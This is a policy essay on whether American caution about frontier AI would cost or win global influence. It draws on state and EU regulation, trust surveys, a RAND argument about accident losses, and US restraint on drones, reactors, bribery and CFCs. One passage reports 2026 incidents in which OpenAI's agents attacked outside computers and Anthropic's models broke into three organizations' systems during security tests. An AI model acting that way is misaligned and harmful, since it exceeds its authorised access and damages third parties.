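California and New York have regulated frontier AI without waiting for Congress. After its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, California passed a law that has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. New York's governor said the law built on California's.

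California meets several of Bradford's conditions. It has a huge market, and many of the leading developers are headquartered there. A published safety framework is also hard to confine to one state, because people anywhere can read it. New York's law is an example of de jure copying, though only inside the United States.

The laws may have changed practice less than this suggests. The leading companies had already published safety policies, and the EU had asked for similar documents in its code of practice before California's law passed. A foreign government that now expects such a document could have taken the idea from California, the EU or the companies themselves.

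A rule is less likely to spread when companies can comply with it without changing what they do elsewhere. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and a company can comply with a notice that only people in Illinois see.

The federal government has also made the state laws less attractive to copy. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A foreign ministry looking for a model may hesitate to choose a law that the US government is trying to overturn.

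### What regulation costs

Europe influences other countries' rules but has few frontier AI companies, which critics blame partly on its own rules. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) finds that the EU depends far more on American digital services than the United States depends on European ones. If strict rules caused this dependence, the United States would be giving up an industry by adopting similar rules, even if other countries copied them.

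Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, gives figures for that case. It cites research finding that complying with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, reduced companies' profits by 8 percent. It also cites a cost of €400,000 per company for the AI Act and a projected 20 percent fall in European AI investment over five years.

The AI Act figures are weaker than they look. They match a forecast that the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, published in 2021, three years before the Act was final. The forecast's €400,000 was an upper figure for a smaller company using a high-risk system. Nobody can measure what the high-risk rules cost, because they don't apply yet.

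The evidence on privacy law is better, since researchers could compare the years before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and cut the number of new apps by half. Some of the lost apps, though, may have relied on data that users would not have wanted to give.

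Companies still complain about the data rules. In November 2026, 16 European business groups told members of the European Parliament that limits on using data would leave Europe reliant on foreign AI, according to *Европа рискует проиграть гонку ИИ из-за собственных законов, пишет FT* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's account of a Financial Times report. Funcas, by contrast, thinks the AI Act could reduce Europe's dependence in the long run if the EU also reformed its capital markets.

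The AI Act cannot explain why Europe fell behind, because it came into force only in 2024. Brookings reports that in 2023 the United States had already attracted about €62.5 billion in private AI investment, compared with €9 billion for the EU and Britain together. Lower salaries and a smaller supply of capital, which Brookings also mentions, contributed to the gap, and the GDPR may have too.

These costs are also a poor guide to what an American law on frontier models would cost. Brookings says that reporting and compliance costs tend to squeeze out start-ups but not to affect large technology companies. A law that covered only the few companies able to afford the largest training runs would spare start-ups, and hiring a few extra staff to comply would not slow the covered companies much. But a mandatory wait before release could cost them far more than the paperwork.

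Nagrath also objects that American companies bear much of the AI Act's cost because they are Europe's main suppliers, and that this could weaken them against China. But Congress cannot remove that cost by declining to regulate, because American companies would still have to follow European rules. The United States would also have no rules of its own to offer as an alternative.

### Whose AI people trust

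People may also prefer AI from a country they believe is careful. The Stimson Center argued in March 2025 that American AI would spread more easily if the public trusted its safety, and that a country which rushed out unsafe models would risk a public backlash against its technology companies.

Survey data give some support to the idea that caution can win influence. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. The EU has the strictest AI law of the three and was the most trusted, but people may prefer it for other reasons.

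The same figures also support the main objection, that trust may not decide purchases. The EU comes first in trust but last in products, while China comes last in trust even though its open models are the most downloaded. Pew asked the general public about regulation, not buyers about products, and an engineer who picks a free model to sort invoices may never think about who regulates its maker.

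Trust probably matters more to a hospital or a tax office, because a minister has to defend the choice after an accident. Such buyers need a way to tell a safe product from one that is only advertised as safe. Otherwise, a developer that spends an extra month on testing looks the same as one that doesn't, and the competition that Brundage describes rewards the one that skips the extra testing. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help if they published their findings. The network of safety institutes could also help if countries accepted results from each other's institutes.

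The incidents of 2026 tested how foreign governments react when American AI goes wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured security tests. By late November the European Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission's AI Office had also reviewed recent incidents with the AI Act's advisory forum, and Brussels was hoping for a global deal on AI after the US midterm elections.

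The accidents made Europe's rules more relevant, because a regulator with power over general-purpose models could demand answers from two American companies. CEPA expected interest in the AI Act to revive in this situation, but a few months is too short a time to see whether other countries will copy it.

The Commission's questions do not show that customers left. Any who did could not easily have used caution as a guide to choosing a supplier, because Anthropic had campaigned for caution and still had accidents. But the public knows about Anthropic's incidents partly because the company disclosed them, and a government may prefer a supplier that admits failures to one that hides them.

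### Winning by having fewer accidents

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson argues that the value of AI to a country is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages these better could overtake one that got advanced AI first, even if nobody admires its caution.

He starts from the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems, including power grids and supply chains. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

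The "pentathlon" in Jackson's title is a set of five races taken from work by Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. In four of them, countries compete to develop AGI, to adopt AI across their economies, to dominate the world's AI ecosystem, and to use AI for military and intelligence purposes. The fifth is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. American debate concentrates on the race to AGI. Jackson argues that managing risk could help in all five, and that neither the American nor the Chinese national strategy treats it as a source of advantage.

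He borrows Jeffrey Ding's idea that a marathon follows the sprint to advanced AI. The winner of the sprint starts benefiting early but has large development debts to repay. Later starters can learn from its mistakes and may avoid much of that spending.

An example with invented numbers shows how a more careful country can benefit more from AI each year, even if it starts later. Country A gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, so it keeps 60. Country B is more careful and starts two years later. It gains only 80 a year but loses only 10 to accidents, so it keeps 70.

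| End of year | Country A's running total | Country B's running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 210 |
| 10 | 600 | 560 |
| 14 | 840 | 840 |
| 15 | 900 | 910 |

B catches up with A at the end of year 14 (60 × 14 = 70 × 12) and passes it in year 15. AI changes every few months, so that is a long time to wait.

The result depends heavily on A's losses, which nobody can forecast well. If A loses 50 a year, B catches up after seven years. If A loses 30, both countries keep 70 a year and B never catches up. B also never catches up if A copies B's safety measures early. Early gains matter more if A can invest them. If future gains are discounted at 5 percent a year, B doesn't catch up until year 22, and at 9 percent it never does.

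Jackson's own illustration gives the later starter a much smaller advantage, with losses from accidents only 5 percent lower than the leader's. He applies it to futures in which accidents destroy almost as much value as AI creates, or slightly more. Catching up quickly depends on losses this large. Suppose both countries gain 100 a year, the leader loses 95, and the second country starts two years later. The leader keeps 5 a year and the second country 9.75, so the second country catches up just over four years after the leader starts. If the leader loses only 40, catching up with the same 5 percent advantage takes 62 years.

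The accidents so far have been minor by this standard. Jackson says they have done relatively modest harm, largely to the people and organizations that caused them. His argument is therefore best understood as a case for caution as insurance, which would help most if accidents became frequent and spread between countries. But a careful country would then also suffer from other countries' accidents, and unless it could protect itself from them, its advantage would be smaller than the example suggests.

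Most of the precautions he recommends would not slow the development of frontier models. Companies could limit how fast agents may act, restrict what they can access, log what each one does and keep a manual way to run essential systems. Data center operators could learn to shut off one misbehaving system without shutting down the rest. A country could do all this and still race to build the best model, so his paper supports careful use of AI much more than pacing.

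Jackson is writing about national advantage, not norms. For that advantage to spread the country's norms, other governments would have to see that AI works better in the careful country and decide to copy how it manages agents, hospitals or power grids. They could do that without buying its models. Jackson also suggests that good ways of assessing and insuring AI could lead more customers abroad to adopt a country's products, because a buyer who can insure a system against failure has less reason to avoid it.

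## What happened when the United States held back other technologies

The United States has restrained itself before its rivals did in several other fields, and those cases can help show whether caution loses or wins influence. It limited exports of armed drones, attached strict conditions to nuclear exports, outlawed bribes to foreign officials, and banned most spray cans that used ozone-depleting gases. Foreign competitors took over much of the trade in drones and reactors. Most of America's competitors eventually accepted similar rules on bribery and the ozone layer.

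### Armed drones

In 1987 the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and members are supposed to refuse almost all such exports. The category included drones, which in 1987 mostly flew one-way missions to test missiles. Modern drones can stay in the air for hours and return to base, but the same rule applied to them. The United States sold drones in this category to France, Italy, Germany and Britain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

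Other countries bought armed drones from China. Iraq got at least four in 2015 after failing to complete a deal for American Predators, and the United Arab Emirates did much the same, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. Jordan and Saudi Arabia also bought Chinese drones, which were much cheaper, according to a 2018 study by RUSI, a British defense think tank. American policy from 2015 required buyers to obey human rights law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. China's only requirement was that the buyer be a state, though it gave priority to states fighting terrorism.

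*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies, according to the full essay in Majalla. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. Armed drones spread despite American restraint, but that restraint affected who got them. *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation* (2022), a later statistical study by the same three researchers, found that before 2011 a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it acquired armed drones. After that, non-democracies were significantly more likely to acquire them.

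The United States sought common rules for armed drone exports only in October 2016, when China was already an established seller. The State Department's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use* of armed drones (2016) affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and encouraged governments to report exports voluntarily. It also said that nothing in it should undermine a state's legitimate interest in making, selling or buying them. It included no reward for exporters that joined and no penalty for those that didn't. The declaration had 48 supporters by the end of the month, but China, Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates were not among them, as Jensen (2016) reported in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*. Turkey was also missing from the original list. Some critics said the text fell below existing American standards, according to Just Security's *Global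 Group of Civil Society Organizations Raise Concerns about U.S.-led Drone Export*. A small group of states worked on more detailed standards in 2017, but these never became a binding agreement.

The United States then loosened its own policy. In 2018 the State Department said it wanted to avoid "ceding export opportunities to competitors." In July 2020 the Trump administration moved drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour into a less restricted category, though close allies had explicitly asked it not to, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. President Biden kept the change. In September 2025 the State Department loosened the policy further by starting to review drone exports the way it reviews fighter aircraft exports. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites an unnamed official who said the policy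 would keep the United States from leaving the market to Turkey and China.

The United States did not quickly win back the market for armed drones. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Turkey had started its own drone industry after it failed to import American models, according to EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Uncrewed Military Systems*. American restraint had therefore helped to create a competitor that no longer needed American drones. The International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) explains that by the 2020s Turkey's best-known drone sold well because it generally cost less or performed better than rival models. However, cheap drones would have won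 some of these customers even if the United States had never refused a sale.

The regime may have had some influence on China, which is not a member. China says that the drones it exports fall just below the regime's strictest category. If that is true, a rule that the United States helped to write affected the design of Chinese weapons. But press and expert reports contradict China's claim, and the American conditions on how buyers may use drones had no comparable influence on China.

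### Civil nuclear exports

The United States dominated the export of nuclear reactors in the 1960s. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and in 1978 Congress tightened the conditions for American exports. A buyer without nuclear weapons must let international inspectors into all its nuclear facilities, even those that contain nothing American. It also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material or transfer it to another country.

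Russia now leads the reactor export market. In February 2026 it was building at least 20 reactors in seven other countries, according to CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026). Prokopenko (2023) put the Russian state company Rosatom's share of the market at 70 percent. Rosatom sells design, construction, fuel, training and spent fuel processing as one package and offers attractive loans. Belarus, for example, got $10 billion in Russian credit for its first plant.

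American conditions probably explain only a small part of this. American companies built few new reactors at home after the 1970s, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 because of cost overruns on two American projects. No American company could match the Russian state's loans. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter conditions than American law requires, promising Washington that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, but days later it still ordered four reactors from South Korea.

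The Heritage Foundation (2025) argues that tight American controls on nuclear technology make little sense now that almost everyone understands it. This is a good argument against restricting ordinary reactor parts, but a weaker one against inspections, which can reveal a weapons program regardless of who built the reactor.

The most important safeguard did not weaken as Russian sales grew. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections, whoever sells them a reactor. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons program, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia, agreed that its members would generally supply only buyers that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The United States had required this since 1978. India was an exception. Russia built reactors there under an agreement it had signed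 before 1992, and in 2008 the United States itself persuaded the group to exempt India.

The extra American conditions have spread less widely. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, finds that American agreements still have the highest non-proliferation standards. It also points out that proliferation research has generally ignored how market changes affect the conditions rival suppliers impose, so some loosening could have gone unnoticed.

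Energy for Growth Hub's *The Global Race for Nuclear Energy Agreements* (2025) predicts that the winner of the nuclear export race "will set norms" on transparency, safety and non-proliferation. People make the same claim about AI. The record only weakly supports it, since Russia has led reactor exports for years and the main rule on inspections is still one that American law required first. Russia has also used its market position for open coercion less than one might expect. OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026) finds that the Kremlin cut off gas to put political pressure on customers but has not done the same with nuclear fuel, though it limited uranium exports to the United States after Washington restricted imports.

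### Foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s, investigators found that hundreds of American companies had made questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Other rich countries did not follow, and several let their companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. Many foreign observers thought the United States was putting its own companies at a disadvantage.

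The economic study *Forbidden Payment* supports the companies' complaints. Its four measures of American business activity in countries where bribery was common all fell sharply after the law passed. Bribery remained about as important as before, so American companies seem to have lost business to competitors that still paid bribes. Opponents of caution predict a very similar outcome for AI.

Business groups lobbied for about a decade to have the law repealed. In 1988, Congress softened it instead and asked the president to negotiate an agreement that would bind other countries. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) attributes both decisions to the complaints about competitiveness. It also finds that light enforcement reduced those complaints, with 52 actions from 1978 through 2000, or little more than two a year. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, argues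 that the government deliberately limited enforcement while it pushed for an international agreement.

The United States got an international convention against foreign bribery in December 1997, when OECD members and several other countries signed one. The next year Congress extended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act to anyone who commits part of the offense on American territory, according to the OECD's *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation*. Prosecutors could now pursue many of the foreign companies that competed with American ones. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay the US authorities $800 million.

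Even under the convention, other countries have put far less effort than the United States into investigating and prosecuting, as Brewster and Dryden write in *Building Multilateral Anticorruption Enforcement*. China has not joined the convention.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new FCPA investigations for 180 days, saying that enforcement was hurting American companies. New guidelines that June allowed cases to resume but gave priority to cases that involved criminal cartels or had cost American companies business. The convention stayed in force, and in March Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint task force against bribery, so other governments still defended the norm after the United States reduced its own effort. Companies may still have less reason to avoid bribery if these countries prosecute less than the United States did.

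### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The United States was one of several countries that acted early to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The American company SC Johnson stopped using them in its spray cans the following year. Sweden was the first country to act, in January 1978, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). The United States followed in March, and Canada, Norway and Denmark also imposed bans. The European Community set limits on CFCs in 1980.

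The American ban covered CFCs only as the propellant in spray cans. Companies could still use them in refrigerators and foam and, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), as solvents or active ingredients. The ban cost spray-can makers little because they could switch to other gases or to pumps. But world production of CFCs began to rise again in the 1980s as other uses grew, so a ban on one product in a few countries could not protect the ozone layer.

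DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, first opposed further limits and then supported international ones. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute this change partly to profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement would create a market for newer chemicals that DuPont could sell. The company also faced the threat of more American regulation, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

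In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998. The agreement restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. It gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and richer members later paid into a fund to help them. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and members replaced the limits with a complete phase-out.

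### What decided the results

Four well-known cases can't establish a general rule, and other things besides American policy changed in each. Still, the results differ enough to suggest which conditions matter.

| Case | What the United States gave up | Who filled the gap | What happened to the norm | What mainly decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | Sales to most countries that wanted them | China, then Turkey | Conditions on use did not spread; the United States loosened its own limits | Cheaper suppliers existed, and Washington sought rules late and offered little |
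| Nuclear exports | Sales to buyers that refused its conditions | Mainly Russia, largely for other reasons | Inspections became a common rule; the stricter American terms spread less | A treaty, inspectors and an agreement among suppliers |
| Foreign bribery | Contracts that depended on bribes | Competitors that still paid | The OECD convention made it a crime in most rich countries; enforcement is uneven | Congress kept the law, and American companies wanted rivals to face the same rule |
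| Ozone | CFCs in most spray cans | Other gases and pumps, often from the same companies | Every UN country joined the Montreal Protocol | Substitutes were affordable, the damage was visible and major producers could profit |

Restraint cost spray-can makers little because they could make the safer substitute themselves. It cost American drone makers a lot because China sold a similar weapon. For everyday tasks, AI is closer to the drone case, since foreign customers can already download capable Chinese models. For the hardest tasks, they have to wait some months for an equivalent to the leading American models.

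The comparison also depends on the kind of caution the United States chooses. Export limits and closed weights can turn customers away, as the drone policy did. Pacing would leave existing American models on sale, so the drone case is much weaker evidence that pacing would reduce American influence.

American companies first tried to get rid of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. When Congress would not repeal it, their next best option was an agreement that bound their rivals too. Drone makers had an easier option, because a president can change export policy without a new law. American precautions on frontier AI are mostly voluntary or depend on the president, so companies that dislike them have more reason to wait for the policy to change than to ask for a treaty.

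Washington has started an AI dialogue with Beijing, but it has not publicly offered to limit American development if China accepts the same limit. Congress could pass a limit that takes effect only once China accepts it. This would resemble Brewster's account of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a strict law that the government did not enforce strictly until long after it passed. American developers would lose none of their lead before China accepted, but nobody would be safer during that time. Access to American chips gives Washington leverage, as trade restrictions did for the countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol.

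There are ways to check compliance with the rules on CFCs, nuclear material and foreign bribery. CFCs came from a limited number of factories and could be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Nuclear inspectors can measure material and look for undeclared facilities. Bribery is secret, but the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act also requires companies listed in the United States to keep accurate accounts, which investigators can examine.

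Verification alone does not explain the outcomes. Outsiders can count many drone sales, but the 2016 declaration contained almost nothing specific for them to check. Inspectors would struggle to tell what an AI data center is computing, but laboratories could keep records of training runs and incidents, much as companies keep accounts. Such records would help most where independent courts and inspectors can demand them, and American officials would be slow to trust records kept in China.

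The United States has sometimes acted alone for many years before other countries agreed to a common rule. It had a broad law against foreign bribery for 20 years before the OECD convention. Fourteen years passed between its nuclear inspection rule and the suppliers' agreement of 1992, and nine between its spray-can ban and the Montreal Protocol. The length of the wait matters less than how much the country loses each year and whether it can recover the loss. Light enforcement kept the cost of the bribery law down, while Turkey used the years of American restraint on drone exports to build an industry that outlasted the restraint.

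In each of these cases, the common rule came more than nine years after the American one. The United States could not wait nearly that long with AI. If American laboratories worked at half speed and Chinese progress did not depend on theirs, a seven-month American lead would last 14 months. The formal negotiations for the Montreal Protocol took only about nine months, however, because diplomats had already agreed on a framework in Vienna in 1985. If a slowdown depended on a treaty, diplomats would therefore need to do most of their work before it began.

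### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of the four cases involved slowing the development of a whole technology. American companies kept improving drones and reactors while the government limited who could buy them, and the FCPA restricted only how companies won business. The cases are therefore more useful for judging export limits and domestic rules than for judging the effects of slowing AI development. They offer little guidance on what would happen if AI began to speed up its own development and a rival reached that point first.

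Software is also much easier to copy, and a downloaded open-weight model needs nothing more from its maker. A country that buys an American drone, by contrast, needs spare parts and ammunition, which Washington can cut off. RUSI estimates that without satellite links, a drone can fly only about 150 to 200 kilometers from its ground station. A reactor needs fuel for decades. No agreement could recall the copies of a model that people already have, whereas the ozone layer can slowly recover once countries stop making CFCs.

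Easy copying also has an advantage for the United States in AI, because an American slowdown would slow some Chinese work too. This was not true of drones or reactors. Turkish engineers could improve their drones without a steady supply of new American ones, and Russian companies did not wait for the next American reactor. To the extent that Chinese AI progress depends on American progress, the drone case overstates how much influence the United States would lose by being cautious about AI.

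AI customers who aren't tied to one company's cloud may also be easier to win back than reactor customers. A country that buys a Russian reactor may depend on Russian fuel and engineers for half a century.

Finally, the countries that negotiated in Montreal had strong evidence of a danger that threatened all of them. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed governments, but they did little damage and people still disagree about what they imply. A worse accident could make other countries want common rules quickly, but if they wait for one, dangerous models may spread before they negotiate.
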